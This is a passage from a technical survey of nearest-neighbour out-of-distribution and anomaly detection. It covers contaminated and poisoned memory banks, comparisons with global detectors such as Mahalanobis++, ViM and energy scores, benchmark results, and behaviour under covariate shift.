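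On the photographs used to develop the method, this filtering gave an AUPRC of 0.108, against 0.095 for adding everything and 0.103 for eight clean photographs. On other photographs, it beat adding everything in all five paired comparisons, by 0.014 on average, but eight clean photographs averaged 0.141 against 0.106 for the filtered set. Kalantary and Khoramdel therefore recommend filtering only when verified photographs are scarce. They tested only one steel dataset, and some planned runs are missing.

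The results of the two experiments are hard to reconcile. Adding everything left about 7.6% defective patches in the stored set but gave 0.095, far better than the 0.076 from deliberately inserting 0.5%. This may be because the 7.6% includes any patch that touches a defect, even if it shows mostly ordinary steel.

Storing unchecked data can also improve detection despite the contamination. Lendering and colleagues report results for a version of AnomalyDINO that stores the entire unlabelled test set, so one defect can match another. On MVTec-AD, its AUROC was 94.2%, lower than the 96.6% achieved by storing one clean photograph, but on VisA it was 90.7%, compared with 87.4%. The greater variety of normal patches may have mattered more on VisA.

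Shrinking the set could make contamination worse. Greedy selection favours examples far from the rest, as defective ones often are. If 50 of 10,000 patches are defective and all unlike one another, a random 1% sample contains 0.5 defective patches on average, but a greedy selection of the same size could include most of the 50. SuperADD's preference for sparse regions carries the same risk. Kalantary and Khoramdel found little difference between greedy and random reduction, but their greedy selection reduced the set by only 5%, so their result is weak evidence about heavy reduction.

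A larger k offers less protection here than in a set of whole images, because a single scratch may cross ten patches and supply ten neighbours. Counting at most one neighbour per photograph would prevent that. Using a larger k and pruning outlying examples both also penalise rare normal cases, since distance alone can't distinguish a rare normal patch from a rare defect. To tell them apart, somebody has to look at the patch or know where it came from.

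### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker who can add to the stored set doesn't need to alter the later query. One planted example is enough when k = 1, but the attacker needs ten when k = 10, and these can be near-copies of one another unless the system removes duplicates.

The risk is greatest when a system automatically stores the inputs it accepts. Suppose k = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the attacker wants the system to accept an input at distance 3 from the nearest stored example. The attacker first submits inputs at distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 along the way. Each is within 0.5 of the one before, so the system accepts and stores them, and then accepts the input at 3. With k = 10, the attacker needs about 50 inputs instead of five. This assumes the attacker can produce inputs with the desired features.

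If the system compares candidates for storage with a fixed, trusted set instead of the growing one, it stores the first of these inputs but not the second. However, it also fails to store inputs that reflect a legitimate change in the product if that change takes them just as far from the original examples.

### Adding and deleting examples

Changing the stored set requires no training, so Weatherly and Lin's detector can prepare for a new product in under 30 seconds on the Jetson. Because each product has its own set and the encoder never changes, adding a product doesn't alter the sets for earlier ones. In a test where detectors learned the 15 MVTec-AD categories one after another, theirs reached an AUROC of 96.8%, compared with 92.5% for PatchCore, which also kept 100 photographs from each earlier category.

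For a fixed k and threshold, adding an example can only lower distances and deleting one can only raise them. An operator can therefore correct a false alarm by adding the flagged input, and a missed defect by deleting the stored examples it matched. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* uses human feedback to correct a PatchCore set in a similar way, without retraining the encoder. But if the defect matched a genuinely normal patch, deleting that patch will cause false alarms on similar normal patches, and only better features can separate them from the defect.

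Deletion is riskier after greedy selection, because one retained example may stand for hundreds of discarded ones. In the set reduced from six numbers, 0 stands for the dense group. Deleting it raises the nearest-neighbour distance of the query 0.2 from 0.2 to 4.8, even though the discarded examples 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 were good. An operator who expects to delete examples should keep the full set on disk and, after a deletion, repeat the selection and set the threshold again.

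## Comparison with eager global models

A global detector scores queries using fitted values, such as one mean per class, instead of a stored set of examples. The memory needed for neighbour distance is justified only if it detects better than such detectors, which depends on the data and the network.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The cheapest rivals use only the logits, the raw scores f_1, …, f_C that a classifier gives its C classes before the softmax. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

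max_c exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_j),

and a low value is suspicious. The energy score is

E(q) = −log Σ exp(f_j),

and a high value is suspicious. When one class dominates, the energy is roughly minus the largest logit. The two scores can disagree, as three invented photographs show:

| Logits for cat and dog | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 99.97% | −10.0 |
| 3 and −5 | 99.97% | −3.0 |
| 10 and 10 | 50% | −10.7 |

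MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives the first and second photographs the same score. The energy score flags the second, which contains little evidence for either class. The third might be a fox that looks like both animals. MSP flags it, but the energy score doesn't, because its energy is the lowest of the three.

Both scores can fail far from the training data. The logits are a linear function of the features plus a constant, so doubling the length of a feature vector roughly doubles the logits. In some directions, a query can therefore get a more confident score the farther it lies from every training example.

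### Mahalanobis distance and ViM

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the usual way of fitting Gaussians to the features. The program computes the mean μ_c of each class, subtracts from every training vector the mean of its own class, and computes a single covariance matrix Σ from the results. The score of a query with features z is

min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2, another has 1 and they are uncorrelated, a query 2 away from the mean scores 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second.

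All the classes share Σ partly because ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, too few to give an invertible covariance matrix for 2,048 features. Pooling the classes solves this but assumes that every class has the same covariance. A later variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the query's distance under one Gaussian fitted to all the data, so a feature with the same average in every class roughly cancels out.

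ViM (virtual-logit matching) uses both the features and the logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures the length R of whatever part of the query's vector lies outside them. It then multiplies R by a constant α, chosen so that αR is on average as large as the top logit in the training data. The result serves as the logit of an extra class, "none of these", and the score is that class's softmax probability:

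exp(αR) / [exp(αR) + Σ exp(f_j)].

With α = 5 and logits of 10 and 2, a query with R = 2 scores 50% and one with R = 3 scores 99.3%. The log-odds of this score are αR + E(q), so the method ranks queries by the sum of the scaled residual and the energy. ViM gets a "none of these" class without OOD training examples.

### One-class support vector machines, isolation forests and autoencoders

People also use three older kinds of detector, often on data other than images. A one-class support vector machine flags a query when

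Σ a_i k(q, x_i)

falls below a threshold, where k is a kernel. With a Gaussian kernel this is the total weight T of locally weighted regression, except that the examples count unequally. Training sets many of the a_i to zero and keeps the rest, called support vectors. The user chooses a number ν, which is the largest share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary and the smallest share that become support vectors. At ν = 1, every example counts equally and the score is a kernel density estimate. This detector is therefore eager without being global.

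Each tree in an isolation forest picks a random feature, cuts the data at a random point between the smallest and largest values present, and repeats this on each side. Unusual examples end up alone after few cuts. If the data are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and one stray value of 100, the first cut isolates the stray 90% of the time. But without the stray in the training data, no tree cuts beyond 10. A query of 1,000 then follows the same path as a query of 10 in every tree and gets the same score, although its nearest neighbour is 990 away.

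An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and rebuilds it. The score is the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version. This score can also miss inputs far from the training data. For example, a linear autoencoder trained on points on the line y = x with coordinates between 0 and 1 will rebuild the point (1000, 1000) perfectly, giving it a score of zero.

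### Data on a circle

Suppose the training data lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the centre and each coordinate has a variance of ½, so a single Gaussian fitted to them puts every point on the circle at a Mahalanobis distance of 1/√½, or about 1.41, and the centre at 0. The centre therefore counts as the most normal point, although no training data lie there, and any threshold that accepts the circle also accepts everything inside it.

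Neighbour distance avoids this problem. With 100 stored examples evenly spaced around the unit circle, a query on the circle is at most about 0.03 from the nearest example, while the centre is 1 away from all of them.

Class labels can allow the global model to identify the centre as an outlier. If each quarter of the circle is a separate class, the four class means lie 0.90 from the centre and the shared standard deviation falls to 0.31 in every direction. The centre is then at a Mahalanobis distance of 2.93 from every class, whereas no point on the circle is more than 2.38 from its own class. A classifier's features often resemble this labelled case, since training pulls each class into its own region.

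### Few samples that are roughly Gaussian

A detector might store five examples with two features: (−10, 0.1), (−5, −0.1), (0, 0), (5, −0.1) and (10, 0.1). They vary a lot in the first feature and hardly at all in the second. A query at (2.5, 0) fits this pattern, but one at (0, 1) does not.

| | Query (2.5, 0) | Query (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.35 | 11.2 |

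Neighbour distance ranks the two queries in the wrong order because the gaps between the stored examples are larger than the deviation it has to detect. The Gaussian uses all five examples to estimate that the second feature stays near zero, even in regions without data.

More data would help the neighbour detector, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of wide directions. Spacing the examples 2 apart instead of 5 takes 11 examples along one wide direction, and a grid with that spacing along ten would take 11¹⁰, about 26 billion. A Gaussian with 11 features has 11 means and 66 variances and covariances, which a few hundred examples would be enough to estimate reasonably well.

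### OpenOOD v1.5

In 2023, *OpenOOD v1.5* compared about 40 methods on common datasets. The figures below are AUROCs for seven methods that work on an already trained classifier, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. ASH sets most of the network's activations for an image to zero, rescales the rest and computes the energy score.

| | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
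|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20% | 89.72% | 55.44% | 74.25% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80% | 92.20% | 76.99% | 86.38% |
| ViM | 88.68% | 93.48% | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |

Neighbour distance had the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 of any method that doesn't change training. On ImageNet it scored five points below MSP, which needs no stored examples. ASH was the weakest of the seven methods on CIFAR-10 but the strongest on ImageNet. No method came first on every dataset, which *OpenOOD v1.5* attributes partly to the inconsistent tests earlier researchers used to develop their methods.

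The number of classes may be another cause. With 1,000 classes, the gaps between them are probably narrow, so a photograph of something new is likely to fall close to a known class. *OpenOOD v1.5* also tested a 200-class subset of ImageNet with the same OOD photographs. On that subset, neighbour distance had a near-OOD AUROC of 81.57%, only 1.8 points behind MSP. But the network also changed, to a ResNet-18, so the number of classes may not explain the whole difference.

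A detector's performance depends on the network it is applied to. ASH and ReAct (which caps large activations) did much worse on vision transformers than on ResNet-50, while relative Mahalanobis distance did better. How the network was trained can matter as much as the choice of detector. Training with AugMix, which randomly alters the training photographs, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.17% to 82.16%.

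"Near" also has a different meaning in the two halves of the table. *OpenOOD v1.5* grouped the OOD datasets by content for CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet it considered content too ambiguous and grouped them by how well detectors had done on them. The near-OOD figures for ImageNet are therefore low partly because that group is made up of the datasets on which detectors had done worse.

### Unit-length features in the global model

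Mahalanobis distance usually performed poorly on ImageNet, but it gave excellent results with a few vision transformers. Müller and Hein traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If features followed a Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, vectors within a class would have nearly the same length. In networks where the method failed, lengths varied widely within and between classes.

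Differences in vector length between classes distort the shared covariance matrix. For example, if class A's vectors have length 10, class B's have length 1, and both classes vary by an angle of about 0.1 radians in the same direction, the sideways spread is 1 for A and 0.1 for B, and the pooled standard deviation is 0.71. A query that deviates from B by 0.5 radians, five times the normal amount, is then only about 0.5 to the side, or 0.7 pooled standard deviations, while an ordinary member of A is at 1.4. After all vectors are scaled to unit length, both classes have a spread of 0.1, and the same query is about five standard deviations out.

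Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales all vectors to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance. They tested it on 44 ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets.

| | Average FPR95 over 44 networks |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled | 38.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unscaled | 41.8% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis, unscaled | 42.5% |
| Neighbour distance | 48.9% |
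| MSP | 52.7% |
| Energy | 53.0% |

Scaling improved Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks, and Mahalanobis++, the scaled version, had a lower average FPR95 than neighbour distance on every one. The unscaled method also accepts short feature vectors as in-distribution, and plain black or single-colour images tend to produce these. With a SwinV2 network, the unscaled method failed 10 of 17 tests on such artificial images, and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

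Scaling accounted for all of neighbour distance's earlier lead on a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training. Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 95.5% without scaling and 44.5% with it, compared with 47.0% for neighbour distance. On a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, neighbour distance had no lead. Its FPR95 was 67.8%, compared with 49.5% for unscaled Mahalanobis distance. Scaling made Mahalanobis distance slightly worse there, at 52.0%.

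Feature scaling probably doesn't explain the 25-point lead that Sun and colleagues found in 2022 for nearest-neighbour detection over SSD+ on contrastive ImageNet features. SSD+ is a Mahalanobis method that already scaled its features, according to Müller and Hein. Its predecessor, SSD, fitted a single Gaussian to all the data, and if SSD+ did the same, that would be a serious handicap with 1,000 classes. The lead therefore seems to reflect a weakness of SSD+ more than of global models in general.

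### Rankings in 2026

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare twelve detectors, including their own, VNS. VNS measures how much a query would add to the diversity of each class's features, and weights the classes by the classifier's probabilities. In practice it stores only the main direction of each class, so it is an eager model. The table gives average AUROCs. It includes AdaSCALE, a successor to ASH that sets how much to rescale each photograph's activations.

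| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNS | 93.13% | 89.27% | 87.48% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled | 91.44% | 85.27% | 88.07% |
| AdaSCALE | 86.64% | 92.12% | 82.49% |
| ASH | 77.42% | 88.71% | 52.21% |
| MSP | 89.83% | 81.55% | 81.03% |
| Neighbour distance | 92.19% | unclear | unclear |

There is still no method that performs best on every model. AdaSCALE leads on ResNet-50, and the scaled relative Mahalanobis distance leads on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where ASH performs close to chance. VNS is the most consistent of these methods, though its developers chose the comparison.

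Neighbour distance remains competitive on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 of 27.52% is second-lowest, after VNS at 26.90%. On CIFAR-100, also with a ResNet-18, it ranks second of the twelve methods by AUROC but ninth by FPR95.

The ImageNet results for neighbour distance are harder to interpret. Pasarkar and Dieng list identical figures for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on all five OOD datasets, with an average of 78.89%, so at least one set must be a mistake. They also chose each method's settings using images of random noise, which Mondal and colleagues found can be a poor basis for choosing k on ImageNet. The true figures could therefore be higher, but they would have to be about ten points higher to match the leading methods.

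Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, also find a global model in front. Their score, VarRatio, starts from Mahalanobis++ distances to every class and computes

log (smallest distance) − log (variance of the distances).

The variance probably helps because an ID photograph is much closer to some classes than to others, while an OOD photograph may be about equally far from all of them. VarRatio has no settings to tune. It did better than Mahalanobis++ on all but one of the 17 networks tested (11 trained on ImageNet and 6 on CIFAR-100).

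### A gain from recognising the dataset

Lee and Kang use VarRatio mainly as a baseline in their warning about the benchmarks. Some researchers fit part of a detector on OOD examples. The usual safeguard is to fit on half of an OOD dataset and test on the other half so that the detector can't just memorise images, but it can still learn to recognise the dataset.

If an OOD dataset contains only plants, and the network places them near its class "daisy", a detector fitted on half of the photographs can learn that anything near "daisy" is OOD. This rule works on the other half but is useless or harmful for detecting tractors.

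To measure the effect, Lee and Kang fitted one linear score on the features in the usual way. They fitted another on several OOD datasets and tested it on a dataset not used for fitting.

| AUROC | Half of each dataset held out | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VarRatio (nothing fitted) | 89.13% | 89.13% |
| ImageNet, linear fit | 98.91% | 91.65% |
| CIFAR-100, VarRatio (nothing fitted) | 80.84% | 80.84% |
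| CIFAR-100, linear fit | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, fitting produced a gain of 9.8 points, which fell to 2.5 under the stricter test. On CIFAR-100, a gain of 13.7 points became a loss of 6.1 under the stricter test.

The false part of the gain depended on whether the input revealed which class a photograph was near. Lee and Kang gave one fit the distances to all the named classes, and another the same distances sorted by size, which hides the names. On every network, the false gain was larger with the named distances. Ordinary overfitting from too many parameters doesn't explain this, because increasing a network from 13 parameters to about 540,000 without changing its input raised the false gain by only 1.6 points.

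Lee and Kang found that choosing a single constant on the validation dataset supplied by *OpenOOD v1.5* did not inflate the results. This is reassuring for neighbour distance, where k is usually the only setting, although they tested a constant other than k. But an unusually high AUROC from a detector fitted on OOD examples deserves little trust until someone tests the detector on a dataset from another source.

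### Hybrids of local and global scores

Classifier scores and neighbour distance tend to miss different inputs. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate this with two classes, cats and dogs, separated by a narrow gap. A fox that falls in the gap is close to both classes, so neighbour distance accepts it, but the classifier gives it low confidence. The classifier can give very high confidence to an input far outside both classes, which neighbour distance rejects.

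Their method, NNGuide, multiplies the two kinds of evidence. It uses a confidence s, normally minus the energy, for which high values are normal. The guided score is

s(q) × mean of s(x_i) cos(x_i, q),

where the mean runs over the k stored examples with the largest products s(x_i) cos(x_i, q). Including s(x_i) favours stored examples that the classifier finds clear, which reduces the influence of odd ones. For example, take stored examples that all have a confidence of 10. A cat with confidence 10 and a cosine of 0.9 to its neighbours scores 10 × 9 = 90. A tractor with confidence 12 and a cosine of 0.3 scores 12 × 3 = 36. Confidence alone would have rated the tractor as more normal.

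Park and colleagues stored 1% of ImageNet's training set and used k = 10. Their average FPR95 figures over five OOD datasets were:

| | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | ViT-B/16 | RegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 40.01% | 88.70% | 38.44% | 24.73% |
| Neighbour distance | 42.73% | 74.24% | 54.45% | 31.26% |
| Mahalanobis, unscaled | 44.58% | 64.87% | 39.34% | 32.15% |
| NNGuide | 27.81% | 65.92% | 34.20% | 16.53% |

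NNGuide did better than both of the scores it combines, neighbour distance and energy, on all four networks. Its advantage was smaller on the 44 networks Müller and Hein tested, where its average FPR95 was 44.8%, compared with 48.9% for neighbour distance and 53.0% for energy. Mahalanobis++ did better than all three, at 34.9%.

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, combine neighbour distance with a Mahalanobis distance computed on different features. The neighbour part uses unit-length vectors from the penultimate layer. The Mahalanobis part uses only the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer of the network, which restores some of the information about magnitude that scaling removes. The score is

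−√n log r_k + log p(q),

where n is the number of features and p is the Gaussian density. A high value is again normal.

| AUROC, ResNet-18 | COMBOOD | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 91.13% | 90.64% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 94.64% | 92.96% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 78.76% | 80.18% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 85.86% | 82.40% |

Most of the far-OOD gain comes from photographs of house numbers, where COMBOOD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 99.06%, compared with 92.67% for neighbour distance. On handwritten digits, COMBOOD does worse than neighbour distance. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it improves the near-OOD average by about half a point, but that test used the OOD datasets of the first *OpenOOD*, so the figures aren't comparable with the later ones. In a test on scanned documents, it cut errors in 500 images from 79 to 39.

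Rajasekaran and colleagues add the two terms without weights to spare the user an arbitrary choice, but the formula still weights them implicitly. With 512 features, doubling r_k lowers the score by about 16 regardless of the data, while the effect of the Gaussian term depends on how many activation layers the network has. They suggest a data-driven way to combine the terms as future work, and the loss on CIFAR-100 suggests it would be worthwhile.

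### Tables instead of pictures

Many detectors work on tables, such as bank transactions or sensor readings, whose columns already have a meaning and need no encoder. The neighbour distance then depends on the units of each column. Recording a weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies its differences by 1,000, so the weight column can dominate the distance. Operators therefore usually standardise the columns first. Mahalanobis distance and isolation forests don't depend on the units.

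*ADBench* (Han, Hu et al., 2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, nearly all tabular or converted to tables. None of the unsupervised algorithms was significantly better than the others.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2024) compared 33 algorithms on 52 tabular datasets. The extended isolation forest, which cuts the data at random angles instead of one column at a time, performed best overall. But the datasets fell into two groups, and k-nearest-neighbour distance came first in the group where anomalies were unusual only compared with nearby points. The extended isolation forest came first in the other group, where anomalies lay in regions that were sparse overall. These comparisons mostly use unlabelled data that already contain some anomalies, which helps isolation forests because the anomalies widen the range in which the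 trees make cuts.

### Memory, time and corrections

The global models are much smaller. With 2,048 features, 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training photographs, the approximate requirements are:

| | Numbers kept | Multiplications per query |
|---|---|---|
| Energy or MSP | none | almost none |
| VNS | 2 million | up to 2 million |
| Mahalanobis++ | 6 million | 6 million |
| Neighbour distance, 1% sample | 26 million | 26 million |
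| Neighbour distance, full set | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion |

The figure for Mahalanobis++ is for a program that multiplies the query by Σ^(−1/2) once and then measures ordinary distances to 1,000 transformed means, as Lee and Kang do. Applying the matrix separately for each class takes about 4 billion multiplications, more than searching the full stored set. Pasarkar and Dieng count the operations of Mahalanobis methods this way. On ResNet-50, they measured 64.66 milliseconds per photograph for the scaled relative version, including the network itself, and 0.78 for VNS. Transforming the query only once would probably avoid much of that difference.

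Reports on the speed of neighbour search also conflict. *OpenOOD v1.5* lists neighbour search among the methods that can take far longer than MSP, whereas Sun and colleagues found no measurable delay with a 1% sample. *OpenOOD v1.5* adds that storing features of individual training examples may expose those examples to privacy attacks, a risk that storing class means largely avoids.

Global models are also harder to correct. When a neighbour detector with k = 1 wrongly flags a photograph, storing that photograph is enough to correct it. Adding the photograph to a class of 1,300 moves the class mean by less than a thousandth of the distance to the photograph, so a global detector will almost certainly flag similar photographs again.

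## What happens when the data distribution shifts

Most of the comparisons so far take their ID queries from the same distribution as the stored set. After deployment, cameras age, hospitals buy new scanners, and people may start sending drawings to a pet classifier. Such covariate shift can make predictions worse because the nearest stored examples are farther away, and it can cause a detector to flag inputs that the classifier still labels correctly.

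### Farther neighbours and worse predictions

Rearranging the density formula gives

r_k ≈ [k / (n c_d p)]^(1/d),

where p is the density of the stored data at the query. If a shift moves queries to a region where p is a hundredth of its usual value, r_k grows by a factor of 100^(1/d). This factor is 3.2 when d = 4, 1.6 when d = 10 and only 1.01 when d = 512.

The harm to a prediction depends on how quickly the target function f can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between them. All k neighbours lie within r_k of the query, so the average of f over them differs from f at the query by at most L r_k. This limits the bias. If the stored outputs also contain independent noise with variance σ², averaging k of them leaves a variance of σ²/k, which the shift doesn't change. The mean squared error is therefore at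 most

L² r_k² + σ²/k.

Suppose f is the probability that an input shows a dog, d is 4, and the shift raises L r_k from 0.1 to 0.32. If the true probability is 0.9, the neighbours' average is at least 0.58, apart from noise, so a k-NN classifier still predicts "dog". If the true probability is 0.7, the average could be as low as 0.38, and the prediction could be wrong. The distance r_k has roughly tripled for both inputs, so a detector with a threshold at twice the usual distance flags both, although only the second alarm may be useful.

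When d = 512, the shift hardly changes the bound on the bias, but only because the neighbours were already almost as far from the input as the rest of the stored set. The prediction was therefore hardly local even before the shift.

The detector also becomes less sensitive in high dimensions, largely because density varies so much among ID queries. The rise in r_k of only 1% is a smaller obstacle, because the random variation in r_k from the choice of stored examples shrinks with d at the same rate. In Gaussian data, the natural logarithm of the density has a standard deviation of √(d/2), which is 1.4 in four dimensions and 16 in 512. A hundredfold fall in density lowers the logarithm by 4.6, which is 3.3 standard deviations in four dimensions but only 0.3 in 512, where it would be hard to notice. Real features vary in fewer directions, so they probably fall between these cases.

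### Transfer exponents

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how well stored data cover the places where new queries fall. Let P be the distribution of the stored examples and Q that of the queries. The transfer exponent γ is a number for which

P(ball of radius r around x) ≥ C r^γ Q(same ball)

holds at every x where queries occur and every small r, for some constant C. If γ = 0, the stored data are at least a fixed fraction as dense as the queries everywhere. A larger γ allows the stored data to thin out faster near some queries. If queries occur where there are no stored data at all, γ is infinite.

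For example, suppose queries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the stored data have density 2x, which falls to zero at x = 0. A stored example lies within r of 0 with probability r², and a query does so with probability r, so γ = 1. With 10,000 stored examples, the nearest one to 0 is typically about 0.01 away, compared with about 0.0001 if the stored data were spread evenly.

If queries fill d dimensions, the definition implies that r_k shrinks no slower than about (k/n)^(1/(d+γ)), so the shift acts like γ extra dimensions. Kpotufe and Martinet prove a matching result for classification with n labelled stored examples and m labelled examples from the new distribution. When the class probabilities are Lipschitz and nothing more is known about them, the excess error over the Bayes-optimal classifier shrinks, constants and logarithms aside, as

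[n^((d+2)/(d+2+γ)) + m]^(−1/(d+2)).

The first term in the brackets is the number of new examples that the stored set is worth. With d = 4 and a million stored examples, the set is worth about 32,000 new ones if γ = 2, but only 1,000 if γ = 6. Labelling 500 new examples would therefore barely help in the first case but help noticeably in the second. Kpotufe and Martinet also describe a procedure that selects examples for labelling only where new labels help, and it does not require the value of γ.

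The transfer exponent is a worst-case measure. In the example above, one badly covered point at x = 0 raises γ to 1 even though the stored data cover most queries well. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A New Similarity Measure for Covariate Shift with Applications to Nonparametric Regression*, average over the queries instead. Their measure is

ρ_h = average over queries x of 1 / P(ball of radius h around x).

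It follows from the error of a simple predictor that averages all the outputs within h of a query. About n P(ball) stored examples lie within that distance, so the noise leaves a variance of roughly σ²/[n P(ball)]. Averaged over queries, the squared error is then at most about

L²h² + σ²ρ_h/n.

When the stored density is 2x, ρ_h grows only slightly faster than 1/h as h shrinks, and 1/h is the rate with no shift. The best choice of h then gives a squared error of about n^(−2/3), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The transfer exponent, a worst-case measure, guarantees only n^(−1/2). With a million stored examples, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.001, so a single sparse region can make the transfer exponent's error bound ten times too large.

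Both theories assume that the labelling rule hasn't changed. They are also more useful for low-dimensional data than for image features, where the error falls extremely slowly even without a shift.

### Full-spectrum tests

*OpenOOD v1.5* tests detectors in a full-spectrum setting, where shifted images of known classes count as ID and the OOD images stay the same. It adds 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption (such as noise and blur) at five strengths. It also adds the 30,000 restyled pictures of ImageNet-R, including paintings, and the 10,000 photographs of ImageNet-V2, which repeats ImageNet's original data collection.

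The near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet falls by more than 10 points for most detectors when the ID test set includes shifted images. It falls from 76.02% to 60.79% for MSP, and from 73.78% to 61.21% for SHE, which compares a query's features with a stored template for each class. These figures understate the drop on the shifted images, because 47% of the ID images are still ordinary photographs. Since the AUROC for a mixture is a weighted average, the AUROC on the shifted images alone must be about 47% for MSP and 50% for SHE, so neither does better than chance at telling blurred or painted images of known classes from images of new classes.

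*OpenOOD v1.5* treats alarms on shifted images as errors for two reasons: a person wouldn't call a blurred dog something new, and rejecting such images wastes the classifier's ability to generalise. The second reason applies only when the classifier is right. Its accuracy is 76.18% on ordinary photographs and 54.35% on a mixture of ordinary and shifted images, which implies about 35% on the shifted images. Most alarms on shifted images may therefore be for images the classifier gets wrong.

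MOS, which groups the classes into a two-level hierarchy, has the smallest drop in AUROC, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Training on photographs randomly altered with AugMix raises SHE's full-spectrum AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best near-OOD result in the comparison. However, an encoder trained to ignore image quality is also less useful for detecting that a camera has deteriorated.

### More sensitive to style than to new classes

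*ImageNet-OOD* measures the two kinds of shift separately. Its OOD dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, drawn from the same larger collection as ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the photographs differ from ImageNet's in content but hardly in style. The researchers removed classes that overlap with ImageNet's in meaning, and all living things, because their categories are inconsistent. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can distinguish from ImageNet's by eye.

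The table gives the average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks when a detector has to separate these new classes from various ID images.

| ID images | Neighbour distance | Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 59.3% | 64.8% | 79.8% |
| Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | 39.7% | 43.6% | 55.5% |
| Restyled (ImageNet-R) | 36.9% | 37.8% | 48.0% |
| Sketches | 26.3% | 30.7% | 46.4% |

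A sketch of a known class had a larger neighbour distance than a photograph of a new class about 74% of the time, so it was wrongly ranked as more likely to be out-of-distribution. If we combine these figures in the proportions of the full-spectrum test, counting ImageNet-V2 as ordinary photographs, neighbour distance has an AUROC of about 50%.

Neighbour distance had the lowest AUROC of the nine detectors even when the ID images were ordinary photographs. On OpenImage-O, an OOD dataset from a different source, it reached 76.0%. Some of its success on other benchmarks may therefore come from detecting the different source of the OOD photographs. However, the networks all had ordinary ImageNet training, which suits neighbour distance poorly.

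A sketch might be a bigger change than a new class in an otherwise similar photograph, which would make the comparison unfair. To check this, the researchers used a separate network, trained on other photographs, to measure how far each image was from its closest ImageNet image. They then compared restyled images with images of new classes at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the restyled images more easily. The paper doesn't report this test for neighbour distance, so part of the gap in the table could reflect the size of the shift.

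Detectors respond to covariate shift even when the network's weights are random. On five such networks, they tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, while their results on the new classes were close to chance. An untrained network has not learned the in-distribution classes, so these responses must come from simple image statistics that the random layers preserve.

*ImageNet-OOD* also tests failure detection, in which a detector should accept only images that the classifier labels correctly. On corrupted, restyled and sketched images, neighbour distance has AUROCs of 51.9%, 52.7% and 47.2%, while MSP has 80.8%, 76.1% and 76.8%. Flagging more shifted images therefore does little to help neighbour distance identify the classifier's mistakes.

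### Alarms on radar images that a classifier gets right

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested neighbour distance on radar images of ten kinds of target. They trained classifiers on simulated images with heavy random noise, which helps them handle real measurements. They also used noisy simulated images as the stored set, and set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. On other noisy simulated images, the actual rate with k = 1 was 1.3% to 1.6%.

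The table gives ranges over four networks for three kinds of shifted image.

| | Share flagged | Accuracy on flagged images | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 92–98% | 83–100% |
| Measured, similar angle | 16–32% | 52–78% | 76–92% |
| Measured, steeper angle | 82–96% | 25–80% | 36–100% |

The detector flagged the noise-free images far more often than the measured ones taken from a similar angle, although the classifiers did better on the noise-free images. The lack of noise made these images unusual but not hard to classify. The detector correctly flagged all the photographs of household objects and all the images of pure noise.

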